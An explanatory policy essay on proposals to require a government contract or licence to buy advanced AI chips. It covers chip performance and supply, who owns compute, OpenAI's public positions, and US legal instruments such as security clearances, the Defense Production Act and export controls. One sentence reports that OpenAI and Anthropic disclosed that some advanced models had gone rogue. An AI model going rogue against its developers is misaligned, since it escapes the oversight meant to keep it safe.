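# Requiring a government contract or licence to buy advanced AI chips

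## What advanced AI chips are and how buyers get them today

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. In the United States anyone with enough money can order these chips without asking the government, and some people concerned with AI safety have proposed changing that. Under a purchase licence, a buyer would need official permission before acquiring certain chips. Under a government-contract condition, only those who hold a contract with the government could acquire them at all. One reported idea from safety discussions at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took the second form and would have covered chips such as Nvidia's A100. Researchers file both rules under compute governance, the use of control over AI chips, or information about them, to steer who develops AI and how. ("Compute" is the computing power that goes into training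 or running AI models, together with the hardware that supplies it.)

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model's output fits the data. Most of that work is multiplication and addition on very large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor finishes one instruction quickly and moves to the next, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, applies the same instruction to many numbers at once. According to teaching material from the University of Illinois, GPUs favour throughput over latency, so common apps would seem very slow on one, but a GPU easily beats an ordinary processor at running a language model or drawing a 3D game.

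Gaming cards are therefore closely related to AI chips. Manufacturers still optimise consumer cards for graphics, while data-centre GPUs have features that speed up the grid arithmetic of AI (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). Memory and connections matter at least as much. The larger A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at about 2,000 gigabytes a second, and a dedicated link moves data between neighbouring A100s at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia (2020) said this link was almost ten times as fast as the standard slot at the time, and advertised a server full of A100s as working like one gigantic GPU. Gaming cards and AI chips differ only in degree, though, so anyone writing a rule about "AI chips" has to choose a numerical threshold.

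### How many chips a large model takes

Computation is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run, the process that produces a model, is the total number of FLOP it uses. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on a database that counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP. Chipmakers usually rate their products the same way, so the two kinds of figure can be compared.

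One example is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on A100s. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (Its datasheet also lists 624 trillion, but only when the chip can skip zeros arranged in a set pattern, so the lower figure applies here.) Chips in a real run fall well short of their rating because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips. The 40% below is an assumption about how far short they fall. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds.

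- One chip, each second: 312 × 10¹² × 0.40 = 1.248 × 10¹⁴ FLOP
- One chip, over 90 days: 1.248 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.70 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (9.70 × 10²⁰) ≈ 103,000

A single A100 would take about 25,000 years. The number of chips needed depends on the assumed efficiency, rising to about 137,000 at 30% and falling to about 82,000 at 50%. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer an extreme case. In December 2026, Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and many of the newest leading models had no estimate. Under the same assumptions, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would need close to a million A100s.

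Training a large model also requires many chips working together. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, which leaves no room for the working data of training, and the largest models have more parameters than that. Engineers therefore split the model and its training data across many chips. The chips exchange partial results at every step, so one slow connection can delay all of them. For this reason, developers train large models in data centres with very fast internal networks, and gaming cards spread across many homes are a poor substitute.

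The computer systems used for AI have grown quickly. According to Grunewald and Phenicie, OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips and reportedly used 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. By March 2025 the leading system was Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 200,000 chips, with a hardware cost of $7 billion and a power draw of 300 megawatts. Epoch AI, the research institute that produces most public figures on AI hardware, estimates that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

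### The A100 and its successors

Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. Epoch AI puts the A100's price at around $12,000. The H100 launched at about $34,000, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and by 2025 buyers were paying nearer $26,000. Epoch's price and performance figures imply that an H100 is a little over three times as fast as an A100, so the 10²⁶ run above would need somewhat more than 30,000 H100s. Although an H100 costs more than an A100, the run would be cheaper on H100s, at roughly $0.8 billion for the chips at the 2025 price, compared with $1.2 billion for A100s. These totals exclude servers, buildings and electricity.

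The same thing happened with the next generation, Blackwell, which Nvidia sells mainly as the GB200 and GB300. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, with spending in 2025 dollars.

| Chip | Computation per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Buyers' spending, last quarter of 2023 | Buyers' spending, last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.65 | $0.2 billion | – |
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | $13.4 billion | $0.6 billion |
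| GB200 | 1.76 | – | $15.5 billion |
| GB300 | 2.33 | – | $32.0 billion |

A GB300 costs more than $30,000. That is about five and a half times the inflation-adjusted launch price of the P100, Nvidia's flagship chip in 2016, but the GB300 performs roughly 200 times as much computation. By Epoch AI's measure, it is roughly three times as fast as an H100, or more. Nvidia has since begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, though Epoch AI notes that it had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

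The A100 is three generations old and had nearly vanished from new sales by the end of 2023. Epoch's study of chip lifespans found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model that a developer trained on it, and 4.5 years for the longest-lived design. The A100 is older than both figures. Many A100s are still running, and enough of them together could still train a large model. But a rule that covered only the A100 would miss nearly all the chips that frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, now buy. A useful rule would have to cover all chips at or above the A100's performance.

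### Who makes them

Production starts with a design, which takes a year or longer. Nvidia is the largest designer. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. AMD is its main American rival in selling chips to others. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium, mostly for their own data centres. Epoch's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, equal in computing power to 2 million H100s. Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, as CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported in September 2026. A company that orders its own design from a manufacturing partner is not a customer in the usual sense, so a rule about "buying" chips would have to state whether such an order counts.

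Almost none of these firms manufacture their own chips. They send their designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which fabricates nearly every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. Its factories build up each chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon. They coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and repeat, over hundreds of steps. For the finest features, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that sits beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC joins the processor and memory in a single package, and other firms assemble the packages into servers.

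Advanced AI chips generally come through the same few firms, which explains much of the interest in controlling AI through its hardware. The main exception is Huawei, which uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls reduced its access to TSMC. Huawei made about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025.

### Who owns them and who rents

Because chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures holdings in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7s, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is theoretical, since real performance also depends on memory, networking and software.

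Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The total is certainly much higher now. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that compute capacity grew 2.6 times over twelve months. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to the estimates that accompany Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and whatever they rent abroad.

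OpenAI and Anthropic own very few advanced chips and rent most of their compute from cloud providers, companies that own chips in data centres and rent out their use. OpenAI's main providers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's are Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers could use in December 2025, owned or rented: about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's range is 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. Together the five had about 6 million, well under half of the compute then running. The 10²⁶ run described earlier, which would need somewhat over 30,000 H100s for three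 months, would have taken up about 2% of OpenAI's compute.

Renting on this scale is expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Because many AI developers rent their chips, a rule that covered only buyers would apply directly to cloud providers and only indirectly to those developers. Developers may be starting to rely a little less on renting, since OpenAI now has its own chip and Anthropic has planned to buy TPUs outright.

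### Money and a place in the queue

A company in the United States can buy any number of AI chips for a domestic data centre without federal permission, whatever it intends to train. It only has to pay for them and wait its turn in the queue. Sending the same chips abroad, or transferring them to certain foreign parties, can require an export licence. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) introduces what governments were already doing about compute with the examples of investment in domestic production, export controls, and subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies. These examples do not include a permit for domestic buyers.

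Fortune (2026) reported in May that chip production cannot keep up with demand because a new factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and manufacturers fear not recovering that cost if demand collapses. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

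Most small buyers skip the factory queue by renting chips. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, described in 2023 how start-ups had to secure credits or contracts with the big cloud companies to get into the field at all. Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its own hardware at the time. Chip sellers and cloud providers already decide who gets scarce chips first, and they do so on commercial grounds.

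## The reported OpenAI idea and what OpenAI has said in public

People at OpenAI have reportedly suggested that access to high-end chips such as the A100 should depend on having a government contract. No first-hand account has come to light, so it is unknown who raised the idea, when, or in what words. It may have been a worked-out proposal, a passing suggestion in a meeting, or hearsay that changed in the retelling. No known OpenAI document adopts the idea, so it should not be cited as company policy.

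The reported idea leaves open which part of government would have to sign the contract, how large the contract would have to be, and what would happen to companies that rent their chips or already own them. OpenAI could probably meet such a condition today because it has a military contract, which it describes in *Our agreement with the Department of War*.

OpenAI's leaders and staff have said a lot publicly about chips and licences, but the licences they asked for were for models. A model licence covers the system a developer trains or releases, so it would apply to a developer that rents all its chips but not to a weather service that owns thousands of chips and trains no large models. A licence to buy chips would do roughly the opposite, applying to the weather service but not the developer. People often conflate the two, which causes much of the confusion about what OpenAI has asked for.

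### Aaronson and the choke point

The early remark closest to the reported idea came from Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who had taken leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In November 2022 he gave a talk to a student group and published the transcript as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. An audience member asked how people could protect themselves from a maliciously designed AI. Aaronson first mentioned using well-behaved AI as a defence. He then turned to regulating AI or slowing its spread, which he had left out of the talk because he doubted that a theoretical computer scientist had any special insight into it.

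Enforcement bothered him. Anyone who builds a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can at least try to track, but nobody can know what code or data is on all the world's computers. He said that with the methods of the time, however, "there is an obvious choke point", GPUs. The best models already needed huge server farms of them, later models would probably need orders of magnitude more, and TSMC made most of the supply.

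His example of a government using the choke point was the Biden administration's recent decision to restrict exports of high-end GPUs to China. He proposed no rule for American buyers. He was five months into the job, called himself a newcomer to the subject, and was giving his own views. He said his colleagues took safety seriously to the point of obsession and talked about it constantly. His remark isn't evidence that they discussed requiring a government contract or licence to buy chips, though they must have discussed many ideas.

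Some of what Aaronson said suggests why a person worried about safety might want few organisations to have large numbers of chips, though he did not draw that conclusion. His main project at OpenAI was a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in a model's choice of words that would later show the text had come from AI. A watermark is of limited use if people can switch to an equally good model without one. OpenAI had already run into this problem with its image generator, DALL-E 2. It had built in filters against pornography and violent images, but within two or three months another developer released Stable Diffusion, which people could use without those filters.

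Aaronson developed this idea further in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. Training costs were heading into the billions of dollars, and he hoped that this alone would keep the best models in the hands of a few companies. If there were only three, only those three would need to agree to adopt a watermark. He admitted that such concentration was bad for democratic input, and he thought the protection would be temporary. Even if everyone else stayed three or four years behind, by 2027 they would have models as good as the leading ones of 2023 or 2024, and they could run them on their own machines without the safeguards.

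Aaronson opposed controls on the machines as long as people were using AI models to make offensive images or fake pornography. He was "willing to live with that world" if the alternative was "an authoritarian crackdown" on what people did with their own computers. But once AI had contributed to someone being killed or targeted, he told Filan, restricting the tools would be both morally justified and politically feasible.

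These remarks do not show what he would have thought of a contract requirement for A100s. Most people would not call a data-centre chip their own computer, and he mentioned the limits on GPU sales to China as a reasonable sort of policy response. But for most purposes he wanted to see harm first, and a purchase rule takes effect before anyone has been hurt.

He did allow for one kind of advance warning. It would depend on a score that rose as systems got smarter, that people could still check at superhuman levels, and that everyone agreed signalled danger above a certain value. If new models were trending towards that value, he thought there would be a "legible argument" for halting progress abruptly, one that people in business and government could follow. He expected that any attempt to halt progress without such an argument would fail to win over the rest of the world.

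### Altman on surplus compute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made compute part of the company's argument about safety in his February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI used AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems generally smarter than humans. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft and published his comments, with Altman's changes marked, in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*. Soares thought that Altman had reworded some passages to leave room for other views but had not changed his position on the important disagreements.

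Altman wrote that the safest course would be for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because of what researchers call a compute overhang, computing power that developers could use for larger models but have not yet used. Li estimates that capacity grew 2.6 times over the past twelve months. At that rate, if all developers stopped training larger models for two years while factories kept making chips, capacity would reach nearly seven times its starting level (2.6 × 2.6). The first developer to resume could then scale up very suddenly, and the result might be far more capable than anything society had learned to handle. If developers use the chips as they arrive, the same growth comes in smaller steps.

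The weak point is the assumption that factories would keep making AI chips as before during a long pause in training. Manufacturers build these chips because AI developers want them, so a pause would probably reduce orders. It is hard to say by how much, since running existing models also takes many chips.

If the argument is right, it lends some support to limiting the total number of chips. It lends much less to requiring a government contract, which might only move chips from one group of buyers to another without reducing the surplus. Altman drew neither conclusion. In the same post, he suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models, and that major governments should have insight into training runs above a certain scale. Both ideas concern how much computation goes into a model, regardless of who bought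 the chips.

### A licence for models

In May 2023 Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee and recommended a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. He also called for independent audits.

When a senator asked where the threshold should lie, Altman said that the easiest measure would be the amount of compute used to create the model, although the number would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he thought would be more accurate but harder to define. Even with a compute threshold, the licence would have covered models rather than chip purchases. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, a developer planning a training run of that size would have needed a licence whether it owned its chips or rented them for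 three months, but a company could still have bought 100,000 chips without one.

Later that month Altman wrote *Governance of superintelligence* with two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They suggested an international authority similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, and could restrict how the developer used its systems. They wrote that tracking compute and energy use could help a great deal in making this workable, so this plan does involve chips, as something for inspectors to count. They also raised the possibility that the leading developers would agree on a maximum rate of improvement per year. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to remain free of licences and audits.

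Some people who watched the Senate hearing still saw it as a threat to hardware access. George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the first iPhone, decided to start a company called the tiny corp after seeing Altman in front of Congress. In June 2023 he said on the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop* that he wondered what the odds were of the government nationalising Nvidia, or of large organisations trying to "clamp down on accessibility of ML [machine learning] compute". Hotz was describing a fear about the future and cited no OpenAI plan.

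His response shows a practical difficulty for any rule that names a particular chip. A contract requirement for "A100s" would not have covered the $15,000 computer that the tiny corp was offering for home and office use. That computer was rated at 738 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 2.4 times the rating of an A100, and cost only slightly more. Its advertised speed and memory match six of the $999 AMD gaming cards that Hotz praised as the best value on the market. Such computers could not, however, replace a data centre.

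### From licences to more chips

By early 2024, Altman's best-known position on chips was that the world needed far more of them. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to expand chip production, which might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The upper figure is a thousand times the hardware cost of Colossus, which was the largest AI system a year later.

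In *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that OpenAI had earlier justified moving quickly partly by arguing that a surplus of compute is dangerous, but its chief executive now wanted to increase the supply enormously. One reader replied that this was unsurprising, since OpenAI had already done more than anyone else to speed up the AI race.

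It is hard to see how Altman's 2023 argument could support building new factories, though there may have been other reasons to build them. A possible defence is that the overhang consists of chips that developers could use but don't, so no surplus builds up if they put every new chip to work immediately. But AI would then improve faster, making the slow improvement that Altman had called safest harder to achieve.

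OpenAI staff co-wrote the main compute governance paper, by Sastry and colleagues, which came out within a week of the Journal's story. Staff can publish research without committing their employer to it, and OpenAI's chief executive was pursuing a different goal. The paper shows that people inside OpenAI were thinking seriously about control through hardware, but it is not a source for the reported A100 idea.

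The company's submissions to the government in 2025 were mostly about getting more built. Responding in March to the White House's request for ideas on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI set out three "scaling principles". The first was that the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount:

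- from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP: one step
- from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP: one more step, for ten times as much extra computation
- from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP: about 0.3 of a step, since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30

This is a rule of thumb, and "intelligence" has no agreed unit. If it is roughly right, it explains why a company that wants steady progress keeps asking for several times more hardware. It also means that only a severe chip rule would hold a developer far back, because losing half its compute would set it back by less than a third of a step. In the same submission, OpenAI did support one kind of chip restriction, export controls to protect the American lead.

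In a September blueprint for American infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) named chips, data, energy and talent as the resources a country needs for AI, and warned that China had 33 nuclear reactors under construction while the United States had none. On 27 October, the company asked the White House to widen the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a federal tax credit for chip factories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*, OpenAI wanted the credit to cover the production of AI servers, AI data centres, and grid equipment such as high-voltage transformers.

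OpenAI's request for a wider tax credit became awkward when the company's remarks led many people to think it wanted taxpayers to guarantee its spending. Altman denied that OpenAI was seeking a bailout for its facilities and said of its plans, "if we get it wrong, that's on us". The credit would have made data centres cheaper to build and equip, while requiring a government contract to buy advanced chips would have made it harder for most companies to equip one at all. Someone who wanted a large supply of chips for a few approved users could favour both, but OpenAI did not present its requests that way.

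### Limits measured by what models can do

The debate in 2026 has been mainly about the models themselves. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from AI company staff, addressed how fast the most advanced systems should develop. By August, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the heads of AI companies were sending Washington many competing proposals and disagreed about whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or containing it. The question was urgent because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that some of their advanced models had gone rogue. Axios expected the outcome to affect who gets access to the best models and whether the government could slow the AI race in an emergency.

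On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the limits would move over time, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The proposal resembles the yearly maximum they suggested with Sutskever in 2023, but this one includes a yardstick suggested by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

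The yardstick is perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probabilities that it gave to the words that actually came next, find their geometric mean, and divide 1 by the result. With N words and probabilities p₁ to p_N:

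perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has some of the properties Aaronson was looking for in 2023. Anyone with the text can check the answers, however capable the model is, and researchers can plot the trend and extend it. It is less clear that anyone could tell from a given perplexity value when a model had become dangerous, which is close to the objection Anthropic raised.

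Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder who led research in 2020 on how prediction improves as compute grows, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer near the limit would have a strong reason to use its next hundred thousand chips for this training.

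A limit on total compute would not have this gap, because reinforcement learning also runs on chips and its FLOP can be added to the rest. But as Altman told the Senate, better methods get more ability out of the same computation, so the threshold would have to keep moving. Altman and Brockman proposed measuring the model instead, with no condition on buying chips. Kaplan's objections were to how they would measure it.

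## How a government-contract condition differs from a licence

In principle, anyone who meets the published criteria can get a licence, whereas a company gets a government contract only if an agency wants its work, can pay for it and prefers it to the other bidders. A start-up with excellent security could therefore qualify for a purchase licence but fail a government-contract condition because no agency needs what it makes. Conversely, a firm could meet the contract condition by writing payroll software for the Navy, although that work would be no evidence that it can be trusted with 50,000 AI chips.

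The two can be hard to tell apart. If Congress capped the number of purchase licences, a qualified applicant could miss out, much as a losing bidder does. If an agency offered a standard unpaid agreement to every company with good enough security, the "contract" would really be a licence. One test is whether the government can turn away a qualified buyer simply because it has no use for that buyer's work.

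People often discuss three other instruments alongside these: export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues; licences for a training run or a developer, like the one Altman recommended to the Senate; and registration, which requires owners to report their chips but not to get permission to have them. Of the five instruments in the table, only the export licence is established in US law on chips. The other rows show how Congress would probably draft such rules.

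| Instrument | Who decides | Test | What the company promises | How access ends | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-contract condition | An agency that wants work done | The agency's needs and its choice among bidders | To do the work on the agreed terms | The contract expires or the agency ends it | Only over how the agency ran the competition or ended the contract |
| Purchase licence | A licensing agency | Published criteria, such as security and intended use | To follow the licence conditions | Expiry, or revocation for a breach | Agency hearing, then the courts |
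| Export licence | BIS, often with other departments | The item, destination, recipient and use | To keep to the approved recipient and use | Expiry, suspension or revocation | Inside the Commerce Department, with little access to courts |
| Registration or reporting | Nobody; the owner files a report | Number or power of chips | Accurate and timely reports | It doesn't; late filers pay fines | Against the fine |
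| Training-run or developer licence | A licensing agency | Size of the run or ability of the model, plus safeguards | Tests, audits and security | The agency stops the run or revokes the licence, but the developer keeps its chips | Agency hearing, then the courts |

A contractor has much weaker protection than a licence holder. Federal contracts normally allow the agency to end them for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. An agency that wants to revoke a licence must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem.

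The promises also differ, because an agency can negotiate each contract separately. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the main law for directing American industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply its AI on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic was refusing to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Under a government-contract condition, a developer that lost its contract over such a dispute could also lose its right to buy chips.

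### Security clearances

The closest thing to a government-contract condition in existing US rules is the facility clearance, which a company needs before its staff can see classified information. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government contracting agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. The company doesn't always need to have won a contract, because a sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders have to see classified information.

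A security agency then decides whether to clear the company. The company must need the information for a legitimate purpose of the US or a foreign government, and access must be consistent with national security. The company must also be organized under American law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager and security officers need personal clearances, and foreign owners must not have too much influence over it. The agency can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect the information. It can also end the clearance when the company no longer needs access, even if the company has followed every rule. The company must then return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The section provides no appeal for a company that loses its clearance.

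If Congress copied this system for chips, large contractors would help decide who could buy them. Microsoft, for example, could sponsor OpenAI, but a developer that no contractor or agency would sponsor couldn't buy the chips. Ending access would also be harder than it is with classified documents, which usually belong to the government, because a company would own the chips it bought. If the company's contract expired, the government would have to let it keep the chips, buy them from it, or force it to sell them, which would probably lead to a claim for compensation.

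Requiring a government need for access makes sense for secrets, because each additional person who knows a secret adds risk and the information exists for the government's purposes. The requirement suits chips less well, because most buyers want them for work unrelated to the government.

### Rated orders

The Defense Production Act also gives government contracts a direct effect on who gets scarce goods. Its regulations allow agencies to give an order one of two priority ratings, DX or DO. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations*, suppliers must put DX orders ahead of DO orders, and both ahead of unrated ones. Each rated order carries a statement that it is for national defence, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) requires the supplier to accept it unless an exception applies. A contractor passes the rating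 on to its own suppliers, so a defence company building a computer for the Pentagon can use it to get chips from Nvidia.

Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 chips this month and has orders for 2,000 rated DX, 8,000 rated DO and 105,000 unrated. It fills the rated orders first, which take 10,000 chips. Customers with unrated orders get the other 90,000 and wait for the remaining 15,000.

The main difference from a government-contract condition is that everyone in this example still has the right to buy chips. A rating also covers only what the government work requires, so a company with a small defence contract could not use the rating to fill a commercial data centre.

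In *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, Dodge (2024) argues that the US government could use ratings to get to the front of the queue for GPUs and build a public cloud, a government-run service that rents out computing. The president would first have to find that GPUs are scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Dodge thinks that shortages would support such a finding, and cites the Biden administration's use of the same power for baby formula in 2022. Under this plan the government would buy the chips itself, which Dodge accepts could displace other important uses in the short run.

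### Licences for nuclear materials

A company can hold plutonium or enriched uranium, which are far more dangerous to handle than advanced AI chips, without working for the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 it needs a licence, usually from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission checks whether the applicant's staff are suitably trained, its buildings and equipment are adequate, and its procedures will protect people. It must refuse a licence that would harm national security or put the public at unreasonable risk. Universities and companies that make reactor fuel hold these licences. An applicant can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

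The United States once had something closer to a contract system for plutonium and enriched uranium. Until 1964 the federal government owned all of these materials in the country, and private companies could use them but not own them. Congress then allowed private ownership but still required licences, which suggests that the government can control a dangerous material without being its owner or main customer.

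Under the nuclear rules, a licence holder must check that the recipient's licence covers the type and quantity of material before handing it over. This duty applies to every transfer, including the first sale, and would be especially useful for chips. It would be much harder to enforce, though, because chipmakers have sold millions of chips and many are already held by people who have never needed permission. The nuclear law is also only a model, since it gives the commission no general power over computer hardware.

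### What export law reaches

Export licensing applies when something crosses a border or reaches a foreigner. BIS keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items and requires a licence to send them to some or all countries, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo on existing powers that could support controls on AI. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains that the State, Defense and Energy departments often take part in licensing decisions. BIS can also control unlisted items if the exporter knows they will help someone build, for example, a missile or a chemical weapon.

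When Nvidia sells chips to an American company for a data centre in Texas, the sale normally isn't an export, so it doesn't need an export licence. Nvidia must refuse the sale if it knows the buyer intends to ship the chips abroad illegally, but it doesn't have to ask BIS whether the buyer is competent or careful.

Export law applies inside the country in a few situations. Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export", so a foreign engineer may need a licence to work on chip designs in California. Using a finished chip generally does not count, because the rule covers technical knowledge and source code, and running a program on an A100 does not normally reveal how to make one.

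In June 2026 BIS used its export powers in a way that disrupted domestic business. It sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the company's new model, Claude Fable 5, including access by foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic temporarily took the model offline for everyone. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider 2026) that the order made it very hard to serve even American customers, because Anthropic would have had to verify who they were. He was unsure how export law covered remote use of a model and said it was hard to judge without seeing the letter.

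A similar letter about chips could cause serious trouble for a cloud provider with many foreign users, but it would be much harder to justify sending one to an American company whose owners, staff and customers were all American. There is also no obvious basis in export law for requiring such a company to get a government contract.

### Could the government ration chips under existing law?

The Defense Production Act gives the president a stronger power than priority ratings, which is to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that, in theory, the government could use it to direct scarce chips to companies that meet licensing requirements written by BIS. If that were lawful, an administration could create a limited purchase licence without a new act of Congress, and it might try to create a government-contract condition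 the same way.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, the Commerce Department would first write a plan listing the chips, the suppliers, the quantities for each purpose and the likely effect on civilian buyers. To control the general distribution of chips in the civilian market, the Commerce Secretary would also have to make the findings about scarcity and defence needs described above, and the president would have to approve them. The department could then issue orders, each with an end date, that require a manufacturer to reserve capacity for rated orders, forbid a company to use certain materials, or set a maximum quantity for a particular use.

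Chips are in short supply, so the finding of scarcity might be easy to make. The finding about defence needs looks harder, because it concerns the government's own need for chips, and the safety argument is that other people might have too many. If the Pentagon could get all the chips it wanted with rated orders, the regulations would normally give Commerce no reason to ration the rest. The shortage could also end, and the power would be weakest when chips were plentiful, which is probably when people worried about unsafe AI would most want controls.

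Lawyers disagree about how far the Act goes. When President Biden used it in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers, critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. The Institute for Law & AI's memo calls that argument legally dubious, and the regulations list orders to stop production or prohibit a use. But the memo also describes licensing chips through allocation as an unlikely and "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the power.

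There are few precedents for using the allocation power. During the Korean War the government rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, according to Rozenshtein in the same article, first published by Lawfare. James Baker, a former military appeals judge, has found that officials have barely used the power since, and described its wording as the kind that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used the power to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but according to the memo, nobody has used it since the Cold War.

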